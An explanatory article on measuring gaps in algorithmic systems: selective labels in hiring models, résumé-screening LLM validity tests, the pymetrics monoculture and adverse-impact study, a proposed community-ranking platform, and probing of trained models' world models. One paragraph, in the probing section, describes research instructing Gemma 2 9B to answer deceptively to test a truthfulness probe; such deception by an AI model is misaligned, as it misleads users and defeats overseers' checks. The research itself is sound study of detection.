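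The weighting also assumes that recruiters did not act on signs of quality that were missing from the data. Without that assumption, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can give only partial answers. The assumption is plausible at this firm because recruiters never met applicants and generally didn't see cover letters. However, they did see the name of each applicant's university, while the models had only its rank and region.

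The third method tests the assumption by comparing strict and lenient recruiters. The firm assigned applications to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot quality that the data did not record, the applicants whom strict recruiters passed should have done better in interviews than those whom lenient recruiters passed. They did no better, and possibly slightly worse. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes earlier studies that used the same method with bail judges.

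This is good evidence that recruiters were not screening out a hidden group of weak candidates, at least among applicants whom some recruiters would interview and others would not. It can't cover applicants whom every recruiter would reject.

The same differences identify marginal applicants, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Among these, the firm hired 8.5% of those in the upper half of exploration scores and 6.3% of those in the lower half. This gap is in the expected direction but smaller than its margin of error. The evidence for the models' higher hiring rates therefore comes mainly from the first two methods.

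### What one firm's hires can establish

The study counts applicants as good if the firm would hire them, a proxy label produced by the firm's own interviewers. If the interviewers underrate some group, a model trained on their decisions will too, however many people from that group it sends to interview. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only 180 of the people in their analysis and promotion records for 233. Among these people, those whom recruiters were more likely to pick were less likely to get a top rating. The models' scores were mostly positively associated with ratings and promotions, and some of these associations were statistically significant. So there is no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better workers, but the sample is too small and too selective to rule it out.

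The theoretical paper *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) models a firm with biased interviewers, where each hire changes how the firm rates later candidates. Choosing from each group in turn until there is enough evidence to tell the groups apart comes close to the best possible policy, even if the firm doesn't know how large the bias is. The model makes the simplifying assumption that every past hire influences later ratings forever, whereas real hiring committees are small and change.

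Li and colleagues also saw no clear learning in their 16 months of data, although learning is the reason to explore. This was partly because the models could learn only from people whom recruiters had actually interviewed. If the exploration rule picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it could learn from only those five. In a simulation where Black applicants' success rate rose steadily to 100%, the exploration rule found the change much sooner than supervised learning did. When the researchers simulated a fall in minority applicants' success rates, the rule cut their share drastically. The 24.3% share would therefore shrink if interviews with those applicants went badly.

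These results all come from one company filling highly skilled jobs, for which over 60% of applicants had a master's degree. Exploration also carried little risk there, because a disappointing interview takes a few hours of staff time. A lender that explores by granting loans could lose the money it lends.

### Filters that act before any score

Exploration cannot help people whose applications never reach the model. Many employers first apply fixed rules in an applicant tracking system, the software that collects and sorts applications. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 2,250 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany for Harvard Business School and the consultancy Accenture. For middle-skill jobs, 48% of employers filtered applicants by whether they had been out of work for more than six months. Such a rule treats people the same whether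 they stopped working because of a difficult pregnancy, a sick parent or a move with a military spouse, and a recruiter never sees their applications.

Keyword rules have a similar effect. Fuller told Harvard Gazette, in *Answer to U.S. labor shortage?* (2021), that veterans often describe their skills in words that employers do not search for. Communications of the ACM's *Algorithmic Hiring Needs a Human Face* reports that filters rejected nurses for having no programming background when they needed only to use a computer. Long lists of requirements make such rejections more likely, and employers rarely shorten them. For mid-level jobs, 72% of employers reused the previous advertisement with few or no changes. Recruiters have little reason to object, since most firms reward them for hiring quickly and cheaply.

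In the survey, 88% of employers agreed that their process screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs, and 94% agreed for mid-level jobs. These answers are opinions, because the executives had no outcomes for the people their filters removed. The report's best-known figure, 27 million "hidden workers" in the United States, includes part-time workers who want more hours and people who have stopped looking for a job, so it doesn't count only people rejected by screening algorithms. Communications of the ACM nevertheless attributes exclusion on this scale to those algorithms.

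Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing rules that exclude people for what they lack with rules that select for the few skills a job requires. To check whether its filters reject people who would succeed, an employer can also list every rule, count the people each one removes, and interview a small random sample of them. If 10% of those people would succeed, 50 interviews would have a more than 99% chance of reaching at least one of them. This check matters more when many employers use the same vendor. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* that some applicants then face a recommended rejection from every job they apply for.

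### Testing language models that read résumés

A language model can screen résumés without training on a firm's past hires, and it might recognise a veteran's experience despite the unfamiliar wording. But the firm observes no outcomes for the people the model rejects, so it needs a test that does not depend on those outcomes.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on pairs of résumés with a known right answer. Starting from 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met every requirement. They made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models had to choose the better résumé in each pair or decline to choose.

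When the résumés differed by one qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written them, and GPT-5 in 83% to 90%. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly in only 44% to 50%. When the résumés differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 99% of the time. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, and for the typical model, only 7% of mistakes were choices of the weaker candidate. A refusal does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but it does a lot if the software treats it as a rejection.

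When candidates were equally qualified, the models should have declined to choose. Most still picked someone in more than a tenth of pairs, sometimes citing better formatting when the formatting was similar. When the researchers forced a choice, the models tended to pick white men least often, though GPT-5's choices were nearly even. Tan and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Singapore.

On anonymised real résumés, the share of correct choices was nine percentage points lower on average. The test is also easy, because the better candidate has everything the other has and more, while real applicants usually have different strengths. A high score shows that a model can find the listed qualifications in a text, but not that those qualifications predict good work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

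*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) applied the same approach to four open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, using 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. The results depended heavily on the form of answer the researchers requested. After they removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, yet it passed the résumé every time they asked for a simple pass or fail. An employer that used only the pass or fail would not see that the résumé had become weaker. When asked to check for each qualification separately, MiniMax-M3 flagged only 26% of the missing requirements, compared with 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

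All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it was presented second, and two chose it less than half the time when it was presented first. Roy and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of surnames associated with disadvantaged castes.

Even if a model usually finds the better candidate, its scores may depend on how people write. For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) created 102 candidates across 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways: as plain bullet points, with redundant summaries, as paragraphs, in AI-polished prose, and with the jumbled layout that file conversion can produce. Automatic checks confirmed that the skills, tasks and years of experience stayed the same. Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and the researchers compared the scores of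 candidates for the same job.

The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78% of pairs. But rewriting the résumés changed 30% of its comparisons. For the other language models in the main results, it changed between 29% and 46%. The researchers broke down the results by type of change for only one model, where jumbled layout had the largest effect, followed by AI polish.

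Some of these changes are harmless, because one in five comparisons was between equally competent candidates, where a tiny shift in score can break a tie. Even if all of those comparisons had changed, at least about 12% of Llama's comparisons between unequal candidates must have changed too. Results from simple keyword matching changed only 4% to 5% of the time, but it put the stronger candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs. Its stability also came partly from the test's design, which kept many key phrases intact. The language models were all small, with at most eight billion parameters, so larger ones may be more consistent. An employer can check its own screener by submitting several versions of one résumé and comparing the scores.

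## Finding the links and communities that separate records hide

An employer can find faults in its own screener by testing several versions of one résumé, but this cannot show what happens to an applicant who is screened by the same software at every firm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, which Cathy O'Neil publicized. After repeated rejections, Behm learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition. Each firm could have an accurate record of one application and one rejection and still miss the pattern, because nothing links its record to those of the other firms.

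### Joining records and comparing them with chance

To look for this kind of gap, an investigator first works out which records concern the same person, group or place, then joins them where the law allows. This may not require names. In the hiring study described below, the software vendor gave researchers an anonymous number for each applicant, and the researchers' university agreed not to try to identify anyone. The joined file should stay with the investigator, because an employer who saw an applicant's earlier rejections might treat them as a reason to reject the applicant again.

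The last step is to compare the joint pattern with what independent decisions would produce. Suppose two employers each reject half of the same 1,000 applicants. If their decisions are independent, about 250 people are rejected by both firms, 500 by only one, and 250 by neither. If the firms use the same model and threshold, 500 are rejected by both and 500 by neither. Either way, each firm's own records show 500 rejections.

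In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) divide the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if firms decided independently. This ratio is 1 for the independent firms in the example and 2 for the firms with a shared model. In their experiments, models trained on the same data reliably had higher ratios. Models adapted from the same large general-purpose model did not always have higher ratios, and the results varied considerably with the method of adaptation. Knowing which firms share a supplier is therefore not enough to tell whether their decisions will coincide.

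A high ratio can also arise without shared software, because managers at different firms may want the same skills or have the same prejudices. Suppose half of the applicants are strong and each firm rejects 20% of them, while the other half are weak and each firm rejects 80%. The average rejection rate is 50%, so if rejections were independent, 6% of people who apply to four firms would be rejected by all four. The actual figure would be 21%, even if the firms had no connection to one another.

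### One vendor and 156 employers

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, published in May 2026, applies this method to real decisions. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used the vendor pymetrics, which Harver now owns, according to General's *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (2026).

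Applicants to these employers play 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those above 0.5. On average, pymetrics does not recommend 41.8% of applications. The researchers don't know what the employers eventually decided, but they count these applications as rejected because a typical position attracts about 2,400, too many for anyone to read.

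### Why pooling positions hides unequal treatment

American regulators use the four-fifths rule to look for possible discrimination. A hiring process shows adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law.

Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes. Its own researchers had reached the same conclusion earlier. But the official guidelines apply to each job separately, and an average over jobs can conceal large differences. The study's authors suggest an example in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias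 and Systemic Rejection* (2026), in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 700 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 1.4 |
| Finance | 300 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 0.6 |
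| Both together | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 1.0 |

Pooling results across positions can hide a disadvantage that exists at every position. Suppose the warehouse model recommends 60% of Black applicants and 80% of white applicants, and the finance model recommends 30% and 40%. Both fail the four-fifths rule. If 80% of Black applicants apply to the warehouse, 80% of white applicants apply to finance, and the rest of each group applies to the other job, the pooled rates are 54% for Black applicants and 48% for white applicants.

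When Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants at 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants at 5.3%. These positions received 26% of all applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people, respectively. Among individual applicants, 31% of Black people and 19% of Asian people applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

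Reports of the study have confused these figures. The summary from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, gives 26% and 15% as shares of applicants. On the study's website, Bommasani and colleagues correctly call them shares of applications. *史丹佛報告：AI徵才歧視非裔 恐陷「演算法單一文化」* (林, 2026) makes a more serious error, reporting that nearly 26% of Black job seekers face systemic exclusion and repeated rejection. The figure shows where people applied, and many of those applicants got a recommendation. The article also presents the imaginary example of warehouses and finance as a finding.

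The number of lost recommendations is a better measure of the harm. If every group applying to the positions with adverse impact had been recommended at the rate of the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black people (7.5% of all they sent) and 29,320 more from Asian people (3.8%) would have passed.

The pooled figures probably look acceptable mainly because many positions with small differences dilute those with large ones. Differences in opposite directions probably cancel out to a lesser extent, since only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants. Grouping positions by occupation also hid the problem, except in architecture and engineering.

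With hundreds of positions, some will fail the test by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. They also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of all applicants had not stated theirs, so the true number of affected applications is probably higher.

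Combining race with gender gives larger figures. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Part of this increase may come from the method, because the highest rate among many small groups tends to exceed the highest rate among a few large ones.

New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but the official guidance appears to let a vendor merge data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately. An auditor who receives only a vendor's total should ask for the counts by position, because nobody can reconstruct them from the total.

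### Rejection from every application

The study also followed individual applicants, about 534,000 of whom applied to more than one position. Some were not recommended for any position, which the researchers call systemic rejection. This happened to 10% of those who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

To find out how much of it independent decisions would produce, they imagine sending a different, randomly chosen applicant to each position:

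baseline = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

Here N is the number of people who made a given number of applications, and sⱼ is the share of applicants that position j recommends. For each person i, the product covers the positions that person applied to. Someone who applied to positions that recommend 70%, 60%, 50% and 50% of applicants would have a baseline chance of 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3% of failing at all four. The baseline is the average of these chances over all N people.

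If every position rejected 41.8% of its applicants, the average rate, the baseline for four applications would be 0.418⁴, or about 3%, less than a third of the observed 10%. The exact baseline depends on which positions people chose, but the observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. The 10% figure is also much more reliable than the 4% for ten applications because it covers 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% amounts to about 21 people.

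One reason for the excess is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days. All its models have 12 games in common, so models that weight the same traits similarly tend to reject the same people. The researchers also found 42 models that more than one company used, though few applicants were assessed by the same one twice.

People who failed everywhere might have applied only for jobs that didn't suit them. Bommasani and colleagues could test this because a vendor can rerun its models for jobs a person never applied for, whereas nobody can observe how a rejected applicant would have done the work. They asked the vendor, pymetrics, to score a random sample of applicants with 495 models and got results for 939 people. Each would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models.

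Because people don't apply for 495 kinds of job, the researchers then limited each person's pool to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that had assessed them. This left an average of 145 models per person. People would have needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendations below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. A recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview would take more applications.

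### The comparison with 83,000 applications

The researchers also looked for systemic rejection in an earlier experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms between 2019 and 2021. Some of those firms may have used algorithms, but probably from different vendors. If rejections were independent, 33.3% of applicants with four applications would have heard from nobody, and the actual figure was 28.9%. With ten applications, the expected figure was 6.4% and the actual figure 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would explain. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess of systemic rejection in the pymetrics data may arise specifically because one vendor screened everybody.

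The comparison is weaker than it looks because the economists invented the applicants. They designed the résumés to be equally appealing, apart from the traits they were testing, such as race and age. Bommasani and colleagues then treated résumés with the same name and traits as one person. This setup removes most of the difference between strong and weak candidates, and that difference can produce systemic rejection even when firms decide separately. Real applicants to those 108 firms might well have shown an excess of systemic rejection too.

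The study has no independent measure of how good its applicants were, as its authors acknowledge. It shows convincingly that the same people tend to fail repeatedly, but not how much of this comes from employers sharing a vendor. A better test would send the same real applicants through several vendors' systems and compare how often the systems' decisions coincide. The findings on adverse impact do not depend on how much the shared vendor contributes. But they may not apply to other kinds of screening, since pymetrics scores applicants on games and many other tools evaluate résumés.

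### Whether a shared algorithm excludes more people

Hedden and Raghavan describe a moral argument that the philosopher Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, makes against systemic rejection. It rests on contractualism, the view that an arrangement is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject it. People whom every employer screens out could reasonably object if employers could easily reduce such exclusion without just moving it to others. Creel would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its screening.

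Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose three people apply for two jobs, and the firms choose one after the other. If both firms use the same ranking, the person at the bottom gets no job, but someone also goes without if the rankings differ. With random rankings, each person's risk is one in three either way. Someone rejected by the first firm may still be hired by the second, because the person the first firm chose is no longer available.

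This is correct, but the hiring study addressed a different question. Pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, so the number who pass its screen is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan argue that passing a screen does people little good unless it changes who gets the job, and the study has no data on that. Their argument comes from idealised models in which all the jobs get filled. They accept that real markets have friction, and that firms pursuing the same few candidates may fail to hire anyone. Zewe (2026), in *The effects of an “algorithmic monoculture” depend on the details*, goes too far in presenting a shared algorithm as less of a problem for job seekers than past research has shown, because the models do not contradict the data.

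Creel's argument might also rest on fairness, if everyone deserves some chance of a job. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness supports it. Even if the fair chances for two candidates were 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain would be closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

Critics also fear that one biased algorithm could shut a whole group out of work. Hedden and Raghavan agree that this could happen if every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, whereas a mixture of algorithms might still leave a few jobs for each group. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared one could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture could do so by accident. They add that a single algorithm may be easier to inspect and correct. The hiring study supports this point, since the researchers could check 1,746 positions only because one company held all the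 data.

Another worry is that the same people will lose every year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that any decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. This is less reassuring for pymetrics, because earning a qualification during the 330 days does not change someone's game results.

They find objections about information more convincing. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates and found that firms with separate, imperfect estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that shared one equally imperfect estimate. Firms using separate systems also try out a wider range of candidates and so learn more. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but it would have to collect everything the firms know, which may not be practical. This matters for representation gaps because one firm's system may include a fact that another's misses,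 but if every firm relies on the same game results, they all lack any fact that the games don't capture.

### Communities as units on a social platform

A hiring vendor can link applications sent by the same person. A feed ranker such as X's scores one post for one viewer at a time and has no representation of a community, but some facts are true only of groups. Suppose each of 100 neighbours would like a cycle path but believes that the other 99 oppose it. A survey would correctly record unanimous support, yet nobody would campaign for the path because the neighbours lack common knowledge of that support. A group has common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

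*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a platform that makes such facts visible. In its model, a community is a set of people, and each person can belong to many. The overlap between two communities, such as Sikhs who live in Boston, is also a community. This structure is a hypergraph, whereas an ordinary social network contains only links between pairs of accounts.

The platform would detect communities from the groups people join, the accounts they follow, the posts they like, and what they watch and write. A detected community would become active once the platform had accepted somebody as its legitimate administrator and enough of its supposed members had opted in.

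The ranking uses two ideas, bridging and balancing, from the Hutchins Commission, which recommended standards for the American press in 1947. A bridging post wins agreement across a community's main divisions. A balancing post represents one side of a dispute, and the platform also shows the other sides. A label that the paper calls social provenance would tell readers which kind of post they are seeing, for instance "Americans agree on" or "Americans are debating". A post might be bridging among Republicans but divisive in the country as a whole, and the platform would label it as both. Readers could open the label marking it as divisive to see a summary of the arguments.

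For post m and community c, the score is

score(m, c) = interest(m, c) × max(bridging(m, c), balancing(m, c))

The platform multiplies this by the reader's devotion to the community, d(c), and by a weight λ(c) that the community pays to raise. It sums the results across all the reader's communities and adds a similar term for how well the post connects the different sides of the reader's identity. The post's share of the total for all posts determines how much of the reader's attention it gets.

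Suppose a reader is equally devoted to a town and a gymnastics club. One post scores 0.72 for the town and another scores 0.54 for the club. If both communities have a weight of 1 and the personal term is left out, the town's post gets 57% of the reader's attention and the club's gets 43%. If the club pays to double its weight, its post gets 60% and the town's drops to 40%, because the reader's attention is limited.

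Individuals could also pay for a higher weight, and both they and communities could accept advertisements instead of paying. The platform would keep part of the money and pay the people who create posts each time someone views them. Weyl and colleagues expect employers to be early customers on work platforms, where a company might pay for posts that connect its divisions.

The paper proposes this design but reports no trial of it. Weyl and colleagues say they have not formalised the system enough to prove that it has any particular property. For a political platform, they suggest starting with experiments that detect communities in existing data, vary the labels and ranking, and measure whether people become less mistaken about one another's views. Field experiments with bridging content have changed which posts people see, but they did not test these labels or payments.

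### Who defines a community and what a label reveals

Under the proposal, a community's boundaries depend heavily on the detection method. Some methods put each person in exactly one group, while others let groups overlap or spread membership so thinly that the groups stop resembling real ones. Weyl and colleagues themselves warn against taking such models at face value. A group that leaves few traces online may never be detected, and the platform would still fail to represent it.

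Choosing an administrator is even harder. Weyl and colleagues consider the local or national government to be the natural representative of a geographic community. This would let a government pay to promote posts labelled as the consensus of its citizens, which is alarming in a country that punishes dissent. Other communities, such as the #MeToo movement, have no obvious representative and might remain in a register until someone claims them. Members could vote to replace an administrator, but the proposal sets a high threshold to deter pressure campaigns. Communities with money would also get more attention. The proposal would subsidise those without it, on the theory that platforms will want them as future customers, but a group that is likely to stay poor may not find this convincing.

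Labels can also reveal what people would rather keep private. A label on a post shows which communities its reader belongs to, and anyone who can see the screen can read it. The overlap between communities can be tiny. In a town of 50,000, if 1% of people belong to a certain faith and an unrelated 1% belong to a support group for an illness, only about five people will belong to both. If a label showed that these five agree, each of them would learn what the other four think. Setting a minimum size for labelled communities would reduce this risk but would leave out the smallest ones.

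The platform would ask people for consent before adding them to a community, but it has to infer that they belong before it can ask, so even people who decline have already been classified. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that most of their analysis assumes public data, which would be unacceptable on most work and entertainment platforms. They suggest that people could reveal different memberships in different settings, so that colleagues, for example, would not see a person's religion. This would limit what other users learn about someone's memberships, but the platform would still know all of them unless it also changed how it stores the data.

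## Testing whether a trained model has learned the structure behind its data

Even when records link applications to a person or posts to a community, a model trained on them may not use those links, so investigators have to test the trained model as well as its data. If a model behaves as if certain states and rules were real, researchers call those states and rules its world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes this idea testable by requiring the tester to write down a set of states and a function φ that assigns every input x to a state φ(x). In the board game Othello, for example, the input is the list of moves so far and the state is the resulting board.

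### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very precisely. Isaac Newton later derived the same orbits from a law of gravitation, which also made it possible to calculate things that Kepler's ellipses did not cover. Both methods predict nearly the same positions, so a list of predicted positions cannot show which one somebody used. The difference appears only when that person has to predict something else, such as the force on a planet.

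A system that acts can also succeed without an accurate world model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, and that contain a component for predicting what each action will do. Some performed well even though these predictions were wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the other learned parts of one program, TD-MPC2, and made it plan with its predictions alone, its performance dropped sharply on the tasks where the predictions were poor. In a version trained on 30 tasks, the correlation between performance and prediction quality was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero.

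### Reading a property from a model's activations

The usual way to look inside a neural network is with a probe. Each layer of the network turns an input into a list of numbers, its activations h. A researcher collects the activations for inputs whose property y is already known, then trains a simple classifier to predict the property from them:

ŷ = softmax(W·h + b)

Here W and b are the numbers the classifier learns, and softmax turns its output into probabilities. The network stays unchanged. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the property can be read from that layer.

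The best-known case is Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a network only on lists of moves and never showed it a board. A probe with an extra non-linear layer could read the colour of each square from the activations, but a linear probe did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes work well if they classify squares as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. A failed probe therefore does not prove that a property is absent from the activations.

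A successful probe can also mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property, or the property may be left over from earlier processing and play no part in the output. A powerful probe can also find patterns in noise. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real labels. If a probe predicts ethnicity with 90% accuracy but also reproduces random labels with 85% accuracy, the 90% is weak evidence that the network represents ethnicity.

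To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of h that lies along the probe's direction w:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h̃ = (0, 4). If the output changes, the network was probably using what the researcher removed, although the removal may also have damaged something else. An unchanged output is inconclusive, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere. The Othello network passes tests of this kind. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier studies found that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses that representation to predict legal moves.

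Other networks use much less of the information a probe can decode from them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the language model Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe for truthfulness in the model. They split the model's activations into thousands of features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 that most affected the answer. Removing shared features changed between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on the number removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

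Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that swapping certain activations in image models that count objects changed the answer, even though probes could recover little information about the count from those activations.

### How the inductive bias probe works

Vafa and colleagues do not look at activations. They examine a model's inductive bias by making it generalise from a few examples, which always fit many different rules. A model that has learned the postulated states should favour rules that depend only on those states. The test has four steps:

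1. Postulate the states and the function φ.
2. Generate many small datasets. In each one, give every state a random output, 0 or 1, so that inputs in the same state always share an output.
3. Adapt a fresh copy of the model to each dataset, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further.
4. Let every copy predict the outputs for the same new inputs, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

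The predictions have no single right answer, because a small dataset may not cover every state. The test therefore scores consistency. Write m(x) for the prediction of an adapted copy. The score for respecting states is

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′))

and the score for distinguishing states is

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

where both probabilities are averages over datasets and pairs of inputs.

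MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes the simplest test case as a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. If the frog starts on pad 1, sequences A (right, stay) and B (right, right, left) end on pad 2, while C (right, right) and D (right, right, stay) end on pad 3. The table shows invented predictions from four adapted copies.

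| Output given to pad 2 and pad 3 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only mistake is in the second row, where the model treats B as if the frog were on pad 3. The pairs on the same pad are A with B and C with D. Across the four copies, these two pairs give eight comparisons, of which seven agree, so R-IB is 7/8 = 0.875. The four pairs on different pads give 16 comparisons, of which ten agree, so D-IB is 1 − 10/16 = 0.375.

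A perfect model would score 1 and 0.5, since half of the datasets give both pads the same output. Vafa and colleagues rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. If coin-flipping counts as 0 for respecting states and a constant output counts as 0 for distinguishing them, the model in the table scores 0.75 on both. Both scores are needed because a model that always outputs 1 respects states perfectly but distinguishes none, while a model that flips coins does the opposite.

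### Orbits and the law of gravity

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained over 99.99% of the variation. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

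They then fine-tuned copies on 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of a planet's state (its mass, relative position and velocity). Because these outputs are continuous, they measured how far apart the predictions were instead of counting exact matches. They compared the results with those of an oracle, a model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

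Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict forces. They gave it the correct force at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits the data, to its predictions for a larger set of simulated systems. Under Newton's law, force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For one sample, the search returned cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The search found a different wrong formula for each of five samples, but recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

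The shifting formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions. All five came from the same fine-tuned network, and if its predictions follow no simple law, a search among sines and exponentials will probably find a different formula in each sample. The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on the planet is proportional to its mass, so the positions alone don't determine the force. The researchers partly compensated by giving the transformer two known forces from every test system, but they gave the oracle the masses directly. The transformer also failed a fairer test on our own solar system, in which the researchers rescaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, which removes the effect of mass.

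### Lily pads and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five types of network on the row of positions, which they call a lattice, and on Othello. After training, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time. The table gives the two scores for three of the networks before and after they learned to predict moves.

| Network | Lattice, respecting | Lattice, distinguishing | Othello, respecting | Othello, distinguishing |
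|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| LSTM, trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.244 | 0.785 | 0.468 | 0.896 |
| Mamba-2, trained | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |

These lattice scores are for five positions. The networks did better with fewer positions, and the transformer consistently did worst. In Othello, the transformer was no better at respecting boards after training on 20 million games, and it was worse at distinguishing them.

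Different boards can allow the same next moves, and the researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards by those moves. They therefore computed the distinguishing score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. The transformer scored 0.458 on the first kind and 0.625 on the second, and all five networks showed this pattern in both games. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, yet the legal moves on its board frequently matched those on the real one. The training task had required only legal moves. This is a representation gap in the sense of "no tendency", because the list of moves played determines the board.

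There is evidence that an Othello network uses an internal representation of the board to find legal moves. But a network can use a representation for the task it was trained on and still not rely on it when learning a new one.

### Whether the scores predict performance on new tasks

If the scores matter in practice, networks with better scores should be better at learning new tasks about the board. Vafa and colleagues tried three such tasks, including judging whether black or white has more tiles, and report that better scores went with better performance. They give correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 for performance and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB), but leave out the signs.

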